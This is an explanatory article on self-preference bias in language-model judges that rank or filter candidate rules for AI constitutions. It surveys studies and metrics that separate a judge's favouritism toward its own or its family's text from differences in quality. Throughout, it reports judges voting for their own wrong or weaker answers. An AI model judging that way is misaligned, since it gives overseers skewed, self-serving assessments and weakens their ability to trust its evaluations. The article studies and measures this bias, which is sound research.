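# Self-preference bias when language models rank or filter candidate rules

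## How language models draft and filter candidate rules

Self-preference bias is the tendency of a language model to favor text it generated beyond what the text's quality warrants. Researchers have studied it mostly where models grade answers, summaries and computer code, but it could also matter where models help write rules for AI systems. Developers and researchers now use language models to propose such rules, score the proposals and cut them down to a shortlist. If the model choosing the shortlist favors its own phrasing, some rules will survive for reasons unrelated to how an AI system should behave.

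Developers write down how their models should behave. Anthropic calls its document for the Claude models a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. In Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic researchers published in 2022, a model revises its answers using written principles and learns from the revisions. A model then judges answers by the same principles, and its judgments replace human preference labels. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, find this method attractive because people can read, cite and dispute the document, whereas ordinary preference training leaves the values implicit in many choices. The method also gives considerable influence to the person or model that chooses the principles.

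A candidate rule is a proposed principle for how an AI system should behave that has not yet been adopted. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) generated this one with the help of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models: "Interact in a friendly, kind, and respectful manner." Most candidates are about that short. A judge is a language model used to rate, compare or check texts. A model family is a set of models from one developer that share a lineage, such as the sizes and versions of Alibaba's Qwen.

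Suppose four candidate rules all ask an assistant to admit uncertainty about medical questions, and a panel of people finds them equally good. A Qwen model, an older Qwen model, a GPT model and a nurse each wrote one. The newer Qwen model then judges many such sets. If it keeps picking its own rule, it shows self-preference. If it keeps picking the older Qwen model's rule over the GPT model's, it shows family preference, a tendency to favor text from other models in its family. If it keeps picking the GPT model's rule over the nurse's, it shows a preference for model-written text, a tendency to favor text by any language model over text by people. The panel's verdict is a reference judgment, which is a verdict from people, a program or independent models that serves as the standard for a judge. Without one, nobody could tell whether the judge was biased or had simply found the best rule.

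### From public input to an adopted rule

Most of the pipelines collect input from people, draft candidate rules, merge duplicates, score the remaining candidates, cut them to a shortlist, and give the shortlist to people who decide, though the details differ.

Candidate rules can be drafted from people's choices between two AI answers, their reasons for those choices, general statements of values, or rules they propose outright. Models often process this material before any scoring starts. Bell and colleagues took free-text answers from PRISM, a survey that asked people what principles AI should follow, and had GPT-4.1 split each answer into separate principles. One respondent wanted an AI that is friendly and uplifting, shows nothing vile or unethical, and remembers past conversations. GPT-4.1 turned this into three sentences that each begin with "AI should". Such rewriting is useful because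 people write informally and pack several ideas into one sentence, but it also means that every candidate is in a model's words by the time a judge sees it. A preference for model-written text over human text then can't affect the ranking, but self-preference and family preference still can if several models did the rewriting.

The choice of drafting model affects which rules get proposed. Ricaud and Galushko (2026), in *Can AI agents make law?*, ran 40 mock assemblies that drafted constitutions for an imaginary community of AI agents. They used six model families, and in each session a single family played every character. The 40 drafts contained 627 clauses. Some themes appeared nearly everywhere, such as protection from arbitrary termination, but each family also had its own recurring emphasis. Half of the Z-AI model's clauses concerned cognitive autonomy and expression, compared with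 12% for GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model. The particular themes probably do not carry over to rules for a customer-facing assistant, because that setting is very different from an imaginary community of machines. It seems likely, though, that the pool of candidates would still depend on the drafter, and even a perfectly fair filter cannot add rules that no drafter wrote.

An embedding model usually does the merging. It turns texts into lists of numbers so that similar texts lie close together, and the pipeline then keeps or writes one rule per cluster. After scoring and shortlisting, the decision passes to people. Bell and colleagues call the output of their method a candidate constitution. They point out that stakeholders have never seen the principles it scores, and they want the constitution discussed and ratified before anyone trains a model on it. Beltoft and colleagues would go further and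 have the final document mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined, with minority wordings printed beside the primary one. They argue that a document that stores only the winners cannot show whether one group keeps losing. Automated filters have the same problem because they normally discard the losing candidates.

People can also be much more involved in the drafting. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a workflow for revising constitutions used to classify content. A person spots a problem and gives a direction, a model revises the relevant section and checks it against the rest, and the person accepts, rejects or redirects the revision. The person sees every proposed change because there is no large pool to filter. This works for fixing one document but hardly for condensing the views of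 thousands of people, which is the kind of task that mainly creates the need for model judges.

### Four ways to score a rule

The scoring step is where a judge's taste matters most, and how much room taste gets depends on what the score measures.

The simplest approach is to ask a model which of two rules is better, or to let it vote on each rule. In Ricaud and Galushko's assemblies, characters voted on each clause after a debate, and the widely shared themes drew almost no dissent except from a character the researchers had written as an opponent. The same model had drafted the clauses and cast the votes. The near-unanimity could mean that the clauses were sensible, that one model playing seven people tends to agree with itself, or that it favored its own text. The experiment was not a test of self-preference and cannot separate these explanations. This kind of scoring leaves the most room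 for a model's taste, because no outside fact constrains the verdict.

Models may also not read short rules carefully when they compare them directly. In *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, Henneking and Beger (2025) asked a model to rate from 1 to 10 how similar one list of principles was to another. As a check, they had it compare a list of five principles with itself, and the mean score was only 5.8. They suspected that the model struggled to match and rate the principles, and that differences in phrasing format might explain part of the result. The test measured similarity rather than quality, but such a low score for identical lists is a reason not to trust the model with fine distinctions between rules.

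Another approach, used in Inverse Constitutional AI, scores a rule by how well it predicts choices that people have already made. The judge model reads two answers to a prompt and identifies which one the rule favors, and a program counts how often that matches the answer a person chose. The score is therefore based on human choices rather than on the judge's opinion of the rule. Bias can still affect the score because the judge has to interpret the rule, for example by deciding which answer is "more respectful". It is plausible that a model interprets its own phrasing more nearly as it was meant, which would make its own rules look more accurate, but the experiments on these pipelines do not settle this.

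Generative social choice, a framework that Sara Fish, Paul Gölz and colleagues proposed in 2023, instead aims for statements that people approve of. A model reads what a person has written about a topic and predicts how strongly that person would agree with a new statement. A model also writes statements meant to suit particular groups, and a selection procedure assembles a short slate in which every sufficiently large group has a statement it can endorse. Self-preference bias would lead the model to overestimate how much people will agree with statements like those it writes. Researchers can check for this error by asking the people whose agreement the model predicted.

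People can also filter candidate rules by voting. In Collective Constitutional AI, as Bell and colleagues summarize it, participants propose principles and then vote on a subset of the candidates. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) reports that about 1,000 people in the United States took part and that the constitution has 75 clauses. The vote count includes no model judgments. A model's preferences could still have an influence before the vote, if the model rewrites or merges proposals, and they can have one afterwards, when a model interprets the clauses to apply them to a given case. The sortition paper, for example, uses GPT-5.2 to rank answers under each of the 75 clauses.

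### Inverse Constitutional AI in detail

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, treat the extraction of rules as a compression problem. The starting point is a dataset of pairwise choices, each with a prompt, two answers and a label for the preferred answer. The goal is a list *c* of at most *n* principles that solves

maximize agreement(*p*ₒ, *p*_M(*c*)) subject to |*c*| ≤ *n*

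where *p*ₒ stands for the original choices and *p*_M(*c*) for the choices that a model *M* makes with the list *c* in its prompt. Agreement is the percentage of identical choices. It is easy to skip over the *M* in this formula, but it means that a constitution is only ever the best one for some particular reader.

The algorithm first gives a model one pair of answers with its label and asks for principles that would explain the choice, written as instructions such as "select the more polite output". By default, two different prompts each ask for several principles per pair, so that the pool contains both general and specific rules, and both positive and negative ones. Many of these principles are nearly identical, so the algorithm clusters them and keeps one at random from each cluster.

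The algorithm then tests the candidate principles. For every pair of answers in the dataset, a model reads both answers along with a batch of principles and classifies each principle as favoring the first answer, favoring the second, or not relevant. The algorithm compares these votes with the human labels and counts each principle's correct, incorrect and irrelevant votes. It discards principles that do not help to reconstruct the labels, along with any that are relevant to less than 10% of the data. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes, without having the model rate the principles themselves, and keeps the top *n*.

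Findeis and colleagues tested how far a judge can follow rules it would not have chosen, using AlpacaEval, a set of 648 answer pairs each labeled by four people. They flipped every label, so that the "preferred" answer was the one people had liked less, and extracted a constitution from 65 of the flipped pairs. GPT-4o agreed with the flipped labels on 27% of unseen pairs without a constitution and 66% with the extracted one in its prompt. On the full dataset the figures were 34% and 61%. Written rules can therefore move a capable judge far from its own preferences. The older GPT-3.5-Turbo did not rise above chance with the same constitutions. Anthropic's Claude models used the best of these constitutions more successfully than GPT-3.5-Turbo did, but somewhat less successfully than GPT-4o.

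The researchers reasonably read the Claude result as a sign that the constitutions do not overfit badly to the model that wrote them. The gap between 66% and 100% still matters for the question of bias. Some of it comes from vague or incomplete rules, and some may come from the judge falling back on its own preferences. The experiment does not measure how much each contributes.

A control in Henneking and Beger's paper gives a rough sense of how much a judge's own preferences affect its predictions. They gave the judge an irrelevant constitution, with principles like preferring cats over dogs, and asked it to predict people's choices. On synthetic pairs in which the rejected answers came from a harmlessness dataset, the judge got 62.5% right. They suspected that it avoided harmful answers even when told to consider only the rules. On real pairs from the same dataset, it got 56.6% right with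 the irrelevant rules and 60.65% with the constitution that Inverse Constitutional AI had extracted, a small gap of about four points on 500 test pairs. When a judge predicts human choices under a set of rules, some of its accuracy can therefore come from its existing preferences rather than from the rules.

### What the successors changed

Henneking and Beger changed the original pipeline to improve the draft principles. The original never rewrites a principle after the first step, so a bad draft is either kept unchanged or discarded. One draft principle was to engage with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. They changed the prompt to ask for more general principles and chose the principle nearest the center of each cluster instead of a random one. A more elaborate version also groups similar preference pairs before drafting and has the model explain three pairs at once. This version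 raised accuracy from 71.2% to 76.2% on pairs with clearly different quality ratings, but made no real difference on the subtler harmlessness data (60.65% against 60.75%).

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) splits the pipeline into three roles, which helps locate bias. The discoverer proposes principles, the annotator says how each principle votes on each pair, and the executor combines the votes into a decision. Any of the three can be a language model, and the executor can also be a simple program, such as a majority vote. The paper's revised procedure, ICAI+, drops weak candidates early, using a small sample, and sends middling ones back to the discoverer to rewrite, with examples of where they succeeded and failed. A program then builds the constitution one principle at a time, each time adding the one that most improves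 majority-vote accuracy on the training data.

The experiments covered three datasets and six model set-ups. With the original style of principles, a language model given the constitution agreed with a simple majority vote over the same principles only 73% of the time. ICAI+ raised agreement to 78% and brought the majority vote's accuracy (64.6%) within a point of the model's (65.5%). This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use a majority vote in the last step to keep a model's preferences out of it. However, the annotator's votes still come from a model. Two different models applying the same principle to the same pair agreed 73% of the time when both judged it relevant, while a model agreed with itself about 81% of the time.

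The gap of about eight points shows that a rule's score depends on which model reads it. It does not show that a model scores its own rules higher, since it measures agreement between annotators, not favoritism toward an author. Clifford and colleagues also found that different discoverers could produce constitutions that differ in content but reconstruct the data about equally well. This leaves room for bias, because when the human data cannot decide between two rules, a judge's preference for one phrasing is enough to determine which is chosen.

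Grounded Constitutional AI, a method from Bell and colleagues, gives the drafting model annotators' written reasons as well as their choices, because a choice alone doesn't show why it was made. In one of their examples, a user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and two answers politely ask for clarification. The annotator preferred the longer one. A model given only that label might draft a rule in favor of detail, but the annotator's explanation was about tone. The shorter answer seemed snarky, and its request to rephrase "in English" seemed dismissive. Without stated reasons, the drafting model fills in its own preferences about what makes a good answer. Supplying the reasons removes some of that influence, though Bell and colleagues acknowledge that the method remains subject to any biases of the models it uses.

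The method then has two tracks. For rules drawn from stated reasons, a model summarizes the five most central candidates in each cluster into one principle, and a judge checks how well that principle predicts the recorded choices. The score is the number of correct predictions divided by the number of relevant pairs plus nine. Adding nine lowers the scores of rules that rarely apply. Rules drawn from general statements of values have no recorded choices to predict, so they are scored by how tight their cluster is, as a proxy for consensus. The final constitution takes the top five from each track.

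To assess the result, Bell and colleagues recruited 101 people and showed 51 of them the new constitution next to one from Inverse Constitutional AI. Of those 51, 41 preferred the new one for themselves and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States. On moral grounding, 43 favored the new one, 2 favored the other, and 6 rated them equally. The comparison is somewhat lopsided because half of the new constitution came from the PRISM statements of values, which were not used for the baseline. The result therefore reflects the effect of asking people for their values at least as much as it reflects the algorithm.

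The other 50 participants rated principles one at a time and showed no significant preference for either constitution's principles. On fairness, the older method's principles scored slightly higher (4.33 against 4.08 out of 5). People preferred one set as a whole but saw almost no difference between individual principles, which is awkward for any pipeline that filters rules one by one, with or without model judges. If careful human readers find single rules this hard to tell apart on merit, differences in merit will do little to limit a judge's bias.

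Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2025), in *Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement*, use model-drafted principles as a means of improving the model itself. The model answers a prompt, then receives a reference answer as a hint. It proposes several principles that might lead from its first attempt toward the reference, and revises the attempt under each one. A revision counts only if it is more similar to the reference than the first attempt was, and its weight equals the gain in similarity. The procedure keeps the principle behind the best revision, or discards the example if no revision comes closer. The model trains on the remaining sequences of attempt, principle and revision, and the cycle repeats on new prompts.

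After four rounds, the three small models' win rates on the AlpacaEval benchmark had risen from 26.9% to 33.4% for Llama, from 30.2% to 38.4% for IBM's Granite and from 30.4% to 40.2% for Qwen. An optional clustering step produced a readable list of principles, which shrank to about half its first-round size as the models increasingly reused existing principles.

The main version of this design has no model judge that could favor its own writing, although one model does nearly everything else. It measures similarity with ROUGE-L, a formula that scores overlap in word sequences regardless of who wrote the text. Model preferences can still affect the results in two weaker ways. A principle survives only if this particular model can use it, so the list necessarily suits the model that wrote it. Some of the reference answers also come from UltraFeedback, a dataset built on AI feedback, so model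 preferences helped shape the target. In one variant, the researchers replaced ROUGE-L with a judge from Microsoft's Phi family, which reintroduces a judge's preferences, though not those of the model that wrote the principles. They recommend that people review the principles after each round.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

The fullest public account of a developer using models on its own rules is OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025). The company recruited more than 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which reasonable people might disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. Participants did not read the Model Spec. To compare their views with it, OpenAI built the Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model that ranks the same four answers according to the Spec's text. With GPT-5 Thinking as the ranker, its rankings agreed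 with the participants' about 80% of the time. The research team then used two methods to look for changes to the Spec that would close the largest gaps.

| Step | Fully automated loop | Human-first loop |
|---|---|---|
| Find disagreements and draft changes | A reasoning model | A researcher |
| Test the drafts | The Model Spec Ranker, against participants' rankings | A reasoning model, against participants' written explanations |
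| Select drafts to take forward | Those that improved agreement with participants | The researcher's proposals, after that check |
| Revise and decide | Research team and internal review | Research team and internal review |

In the automated loop, models both drafted and filtered candidate rules. As in Inverse Constitutional AI, the filter scored drafts against human choices, passing a draft if it brought the ranker closer to what people had chosen. It did not use a model's stated preference between wordings. This limits the influence of a model's taste but doesn't remove it. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranker had earlier training on data related to human preferences, which likely affects how it reads the Spec, and that the loop's results can change with the base model. The company lists tests across different base models as future work. It does not name the reasoning model that wrote the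 drafts, so an outsider cannot tell whether the drafter and ranker were the same model or only came from the same developer.

OpenAI compared two routes, one led by a researcher and one automated. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated loop missed this. However, a researcher cannot read everything once the number of participants grows. The team did not ask the participants to check the final proposals from either route. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally against safety policy, product plans and risks that the data could not show. It added some to the Spec, deferred some, and rejected others on principle or because they were not feasible.

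OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes employees handling routine updates to the document. Anyone at the company can propose a change, dozens of employees have contributed text directly, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final updates. It doesn't mention models drafting any text. Based on public information, the automated loop is therefore one experiment that fed into a largely human process.

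There is less evidence that Anthropic used models to rank or filter rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors, but the byline does not specify what each author contributed. The models may have drafted passages, commented on drafts, or contributed in some other way, and authorship is no evidence that they ranked or filtered rules. The document also explains that Claude is its primary audience, and that the developers want Claude to understand and ideally agree with its reasoning. That aim would be reason enough to consult the models on the text, whether or not they were also used as judges.

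## Measuring self-preference apart from quality

A judge that keeps picking its own text may be right to do so. Suppose a Qwen model compares its own candidate rules with a GPT model's and picks its own in 74 of 100 pairs. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, correct for the quality of the text with a subtraction:

Bias = self-preference rate − true win rate

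The self-preference rate is the average probability that the judge votes for its own text. The true win rate is the share of pairs in which that text is better according to a reference judgment. If the Qwen model's self-preference rate is 74% and a panel of people prefers its rule in 60 of the 100 pairs, the bias is 74 − 60 = 14 percentage points.

This total combines two kinds of error. Say the judge picks its own rule in 54 of the 60 pairs where the panel also prefers it, and in 20 of the 40 pairs where the panel prefers the GPT model's rule. Those 20 wins are unearned credit. The 6 pairs in which the judge passed over its own better rule are unrecognized merit, and they pull the total the other way:

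Bias = (1 − *w*) × *h* − *w* × (1 − *m*) = 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.14

Here *w* is the true win rate, *h* is how often the judge picks its own text when that text is worse by an independent standard, and *m* is how often it picks its own text when that text is better. The rate *h* measures harmful self-preference and is called the harmful rate below.

The total can mislead in both directions. A judge that picks winners at random has a self-preference rate of 50%. If its own texts should win half the time, its measured bias is zero, even though half its verdicts are wrong. If they should win only 10% of the time, its measured bias is 40 points, even though it doesn't favor its own texts. A weak writer that judges at random therefore looks heavily biased, which matters for several published results.

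### Tasks with an answer key

The cleanest way to find the true win rate is to use questions with checkable answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used the 500 mathematics problems of MATH500, 1,000 multiple-choice questions sampled from the MMLU knowledge test, and the coding problems of MBPP+, where a program runs each answer against test cases. Eleven judges from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of seven other models, which ranged from a one-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o. All the judges faced the same opponents, since a judge with weaker opponents would be right to pick itself more often.

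Each judge compared every pair of answers twice, once in each order, because many judges are swayed by the order in which options appear (position bias). Two contradictory verdicts counted as a tie. To separate deserved from undeserved wins, the researchers looked at cases where exactly one of the two answers was correct.

Across the eleven judges, models that solved more problems also judged more accurately. The correlation between solving accuracy and judging accuracy was 0.80 for mathematics, 0.71 for factual questions and 0.90 for code. The better solvers also picked their own answers more often, and they were mostly right. When Qwen2.5-72B, the largest Qwen judge, picked its own answer in a case with exactly one correct answer, it was right 97% of the time on mathematics, 84% on factual questions and 85% on code. A study that measured only how often this model picked its own answers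 would have counted many correct judgments as bias.

Self-preference is worse on problems that a strong model gets wrong. Qwen2.5-72B picked its own wrong answer 86% of the time on MATH500 problems that it missed and its opponent solved. Chen and colleagues conclude that more capable models make fewer mistakes but favor their own wrong answers more strongly when they do. They see this as a risk for oversight, because a strong judge might dismiss better answers from other models.

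The 86% could mislead because it is an unweighted average of seven rates, one per opponent. Five of them are 100%, while the rates against GPT-4o and Mistral-Small are 53% and 50%. A model this good at mathematics rarely fails where a very small model succeeds, so some of the 100% rates probably come from only a few problems. When Roytburg and colleagues reran the experiment, they had only 20 usable cases of this kind for Qwen2.5-72B, and its average probability of voting for its own wrong answer was 54%.

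The 86% also may not be comparable with the 55% of all MATH500 comparisons in which the same model picked itself, because the two rates seem to treat ties differently. For instance, Qwen2.5-3B picked itself over GPT-4o on only six of the 500 problems (1.2%), yet its harmful rate against GPT-4o is 36%. A three-billion-parameter model misses many problems that GPT-4o solves, so 36% of them must be far more than six.

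The link between capability and harmful self-preference also varies by model family. On MATH500, the rate of harmful self-preference among Qwen judges rises from 57.5% for the smallest to 86% for the largest. Among Llama judges it is almost flat, at 33% for the smallest and 34% for Llama-3.3-70B. On the factual questions, the rate rises steeply in both families.

Even with perfect answer keys, the harmful rate doesn't establish favoritism. A model that failed to solve a problem probably lacks something it needs to recognize the correct solution, so it might have voted just as badly if another model had written the wrong answer.

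### Reference judgments from other models

Open-ended tasks have no answer key for helpfulness, so *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes its reference judgments from three models outside the families under test: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The three models judge each pair of answers by majority vote. The paper's DBG score, named for the difference between the biased judge and the "gold" judge, is the win rate that a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate that the three models give them.

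One comparison on AlpacaEval's everyday instructions shows why the reference is necessary. Qwen2.5-72B, judging its own answers against those of Llama-3.1-70B, gave itself a win rate of 52.3%. The three reference models gave Qwen 54.5%, so its DBG score is −2.2 points, meaning that Qwen, if anything, slightly underrated its own answers. Llama, judging the same pairs, gave Qwen 50.0%, so a comparison of only Qwen's and Llama's judgments would have suggested that Qwen slightly favored itself.

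The reasoning behind the score starts from a simple model of a judge. A judge's score for a text is the text's quality plus, for its own text only, a bonus *b*. If δ is the quality of the judge's own text minus the quality of the rival text, then

probability that the judge picks its own text = σ(δ + *b*)

probability that an unbiased judge picks it = σ(δ)

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns a difference in scores into a probability. The DBG score is the average of σ(δ + *b*) − σ(δ). For a small bonus this is roughly the average slope of the curve multiplied by the average bonus, provided that the bonus is not strongly related to the quality gap.

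The slope is steepest where the two texts are equally good, so a given bonus has the most effect there. A bonus of 0.4 raises the judge's probability of picking its own text from 50% to 60% when the texts are equally good, but only from 88% to 92% when its own text is already much better (δ = 2). A judge with a constant bias will therefore show a higher DBG score on evenly matched texts than on unevenly matched ones, which makes scores from different sets of opponents hard to compare.

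The DBG score depends on the three reference models being fair on average. Chen and colleagues compared the reference models' judgments with people's on 100 AlpacaEval instructions, using answers from a large and a small Llama model. People gave the large model a win rate of 63%, and the reference models gave it 66%. The two agreed on only 74 of the 100 individual pairs, so the win rates were similar because the disagreements mostly cancelled out. They might not cancel for other pairs of models. The DBG score will understate a judge's bias if the reference models favor the same style as the judge, because it will count that preference as quality, and will overstate the bias if they disfavor that style.

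Chen and colleagues found less self-preference bias in larger judges. They paired Qwen judges of different sizes with Llama-3.1-70B on AlpacaEval. The smallest judge, with 0.5 billion parameters, had a DBG score of 41.7 points, compared with 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter judge. They therefore recommend using larger models as judges. This seems to conflict with the finding that stronger models favor their own wrong answers more strongly in mathematics.

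The DBG score corrects for the quality of a model's answers but not for the quality of its judging. A tiny model will usually write a worse answer than a 70-billion-parameter model. If the tiny model's answers deserved to win 8% of the time and it judged at random, it would pick its own answers 50% of the time, and its DBG score would be 42 points.

### Comparing mistakes by the judge with mistakes by others

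Roytburg and colleagues added a control for exactly this problem, which they call the evaluator quality baseline. They start with a case in which the judge's own answer lost to a rival answer according to the answer key or the reference judgment. They then find another model whose answer to the same question also lost to that rival answer, and swap it in for the judge's own. The judge now faces an equally hard question and the same rival answer, but none of the text is its own. The measure of bias is the change in its vote:

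Surplus = average of [probability of voting for its own losing answer − probability of voting for the other model's losing answer]

If several other models' answers also lost, the researchers average over them. They also average over both presentation orders.

On factual questions, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 62%. It voted for wrong answers written by other models with a probability of about 43%. Most of the apparent self-preference therefore came from the model's difficulty with the questions, but a gap of 19 percentage points remained.

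The researchers applied this control to reruns of four earlier sets of experiments, using 37,448 evaluation pairs. On AlpacaEval they reused the answers from the DBG study, which makes it possible to set the two measures side by side. All figures are for Qwen judges whose answers competed with those of Llama-3.1-70B:

| Judge | DBG score (points) | Probability of voting for its own losing answers | Surplus over other models' losing answers (points) |
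|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 41.7 | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.1 | 24.9% | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.6 | 22.3% | 11.9 |

The smallest model has by far the highest DBG score but no surplus, because its votes were nearly random regardless of who wrote the answers. The larger models have DBG scores near zero, yet they voted for their own losing answers clearly more often than for other models' losing answers. Their DBG scores are low because these undeserved votes are offset by cases where they voted against their own winning answers. This evidence supports preferring larger judges for accuracy, but not for avoiding favoritism.

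The paper's abstract and introduction describe its two headline numbers differently. The abstract reads as if 51% of the earlier findings remained statistically significant and these covered 89.6% of all self-preference. In the introduction, 89.6% is the share of measured self-preference that evaluator uncertainty accounts for. The results table and the conclusion support the introduction. Each row of the table gives the percentage by which the harmful rate falls for one combination of judge and dataset once the control is subtracted. The average fall is 89.6% across 50 rows, excluding four rows on news summaries. The conclusion likewise puts the remaining self-preference at 10.4%.

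The 51% is roughly the share of rows in which a significant surplus remains (28 of 54). The introduction also gives 44% as the share of experiments with no bias or negative bias, but the table has 21 such rows out of 54, or 39%.

The average fall of 89.6% does not mean that self-preference is a tenth as large as people thought, because the original rate counted every vote for a judge's own losing answer, including votes that an unsure judge would cast for any model's losing answer. The average also includes rows in which the fall exceeds 100% because the judge voted for other models' losing answers more often than for its own. These rows offset others with a real surplus of votes for the judge's own losing answers. In the 28 rows that remain significant, about a quarter of the original rate is left on average, and the surplus ranges from 1 to 23 points. Selecting only the significant rows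 exaggerates the typical effect somewhat, but these amounts are not negligible.

Open-ended tasks retained more of the effect than mathematics did. On MATH500, only 2 of the 11 judges had a significant surplus. Across everyday instructions, translation and truthfulness, 11 of 14 judge-task pairs did, and the three exceptions were all small Qwen models on everyday instructions. Judging candidate rules is much closer to these tasks than to mathematics, so the low overall average may understate the bias in judging rules. On news summaries, however, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo voted for their own weaker summaries 18 to 23 points less often than for other models' weaker summaries.

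The control is weaker on open-ended tasks because it matches answers only on whether they lost, and some losing answers are nearly as good as the winner while others are much worse. If a judge's own losing answers tend to be the better ones, it will vote for them more often without favoring itself. Roytburg and colleagues found that the judges' win rates correlated closely (0.85) with those of the models they were matched with, which is somewhat reassuring. For the tasks with answer keys, they also tried using only wrong answers that matched the judge's own, and using only the two models closest to the judge in accuracy. The results were broadly similar, although the surplus changed sign for a few models. Some of the matched answers came from the judge's own family, so any family preference would raise the control figure and hide part of the bias, but excluding those answers made little difference.

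In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead used only pairs of answers of roughly equal quality. Two models, GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini-2.5-Pro, scored 20 models' answers to 100 questions on a ten-point scale. The researchers kept pairs whose average scores differed by at most 0.25, the smallest step on the scale. They also excluded judges that failed to spot the better answer in at least 80% of pairs with a large quality gap, so that a judge couldn't pass as fair by guessing. Finally, to remove general preferences for a style, they subtracted a baseline measured on comparisons that didn't include the judge's own answers.

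The method's weak point is its definition of equal quality. The two scoring models differed by more than 0.25 on just over half of the individual answers, so they often disagreed by more than the threshold for calling two answers equal. Averaging the two scores helps, and on deliberately difficult cases the resulting labels matched the majority of three human experts 79.8% of the time. Using this method, Yang and colleagues found that capability was often unrelated to low bias, or negatively related to it. This finding fits the surpluses of the larger Qwen judges better than it fits the DBG scores.

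### Comparing different judges on the same text

All of these corrections need an outside judgment of which text is better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing judges with one another. If a Qwen judge supports Qwen answers more than other judges support the same answers, the quality of the answers can't explain the difference.

One experiment used a crossed design, in which every judge evaluates every pair of candidates. Four model families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi, from the Chinese company 01.AI) supplied both the judges and the answers. With 194 prompts, six pairs of families, two presentation orders and four judges, this came to 9,312 judgments. Each judge saw answers from another model in its family but never its own, so the experiment measures family preference rather than self-preference. The same calculation would measure self-preference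 if the judges evaluated their own answers.

Let *P*(*j*, *c*) be the average support that judge family *j* gives to candidate family *c*, where 1 means that the candidate always wins. Each of these 16 numbers is a sum of four parts:

*P*(*j*, *c*) = mean + judge effect + candidate effect + interaction

The judge effect is how favorably judge *j* rates candidates overall. The candidate effect is how favorably the judges as a group rate family *c*, which reflects quality. The interaction is specific to the pairing of judge and candidate, and it includes family preference. The effects are deviations from an average, so the candidate effects sum to zero, and the interactions sum to zero for each judge and for each candidate.

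In a pairwise comparison, a judge divides one unit of support between two candidates. Each judge's support therefore averages 0.5 and sums to 2 across the four families, so the overall mean is 0.5 and the judge effect is zero.

The obvious way to measure a judge's family preference is to compare its support for its own family with its average support for the other three. Imagine a table with a row for each judge and a column for each candidate. This comparison runs along a row. Since the row sums to 2, the other three entries must average (2 − own-family support) / 3, and the difference works out as

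row-wise score = 4/3 × (own-family support − 0.5) = 4/3 × (candidate effect + interaction)

This measurement still includes the candidate effect, so the better a model family's answers are, the more biased its own judge will look.

The corrected score runs down a column instead. It takes the support that a family receives from its own judge and subtracts the average support that it receives from the other three judges. The candidate effect is the same in all four entries, so it cancels. The interactions in the column sum to zero, which means that the other three average minus one third of the own-family interaction. That leaves

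column-wise score = 4/3 × interaction

The published figures for Qwen and Yi show how much difference this makes:

| | Qwen | Yi |
|---|---|---|
| Support from its own family's judge | 0.620 | 0.497 |
| Average support from the other three judges | 0.544 | 0.421 |
| Row-wise score | 4/3 × (0.620 − 0.5) = 0.160 | 4/3 × (0.497 − 0.5) = −0.004 |
| Column-wise score | 0.620 − 0.544 = 0.076 | 0.497 − 0.421 = 0.076 |

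The Qwen judge looks strongly biased and the Yi judge looks fair on the row-wise score, but on the column-wise score each gives its own family 7.6 points more support than the other judges do. The scores differ because of the candidate effect. The judges as a group favored Qwen's answers, which adds 0.084 to Qwen's row-wise score, and rated Yi's poorly, which subtracts 0.080 from Yi's. Across all four families, the row-wise scores had a correlation of 0.95 with a standard estimate of answer quality, so they mostly measured quality.

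The judge effect disappears here only because pairwise support has a fixed sum. It would remain with direct rating, where a judge scores each text separately. A lenient Qwen judge might give every text an extra point, which would make Qwen's column-wise score too high. Subtracting each judge's average rating before comparing down the columns corrects this.

Even after the correction, differences in judges' discernment can be mistaken for bias. Judges that often contradict themselves give every candidate support close to 0.5. If the Yi judge were simply less discerning than the others, it would support Yi's weak answers at about 0.5 while the others gave them less support, and its column-wise score would be positive without any favoritism. Its actual support for them is 0.497. An unusually discerning Qwen judge could likewise get a positive score without favoritism, because it would support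 Qwen's strong answers more than less discerning judges did. The Qwen judge was in fact the most consistent of the four when the order of the answers changed.

Poor discernment doesn't explain all of the apparent self-preference. The other judges gave Gemma's answers 0.459 on average, and the Gemma judge gave them 0.543. Poor discernment would move the score toward 0.5, but not past it. For Qwen and Yi, a useful check would be how strongly each judge separates the families other than its own. If the Yi judge also scores Llama and Gemma almost the same where other judges' scores differ clearly, part of its apparent family preference is probably noise.

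### What carries over to candidate rules

No program can check whether one candidate rule, such as "admit uncertainty about medical questions", is better than another, such as "refer medical questions to a professional". The closest available measure is how well a rule predicts people's past choices, which Inverse Constitutional AI computes. This measure could show whether a judge favors its own rules over rules that predict better. But it is an imperfect measure of quality, because a good rule may require behavior that people have not rewarded in the past.

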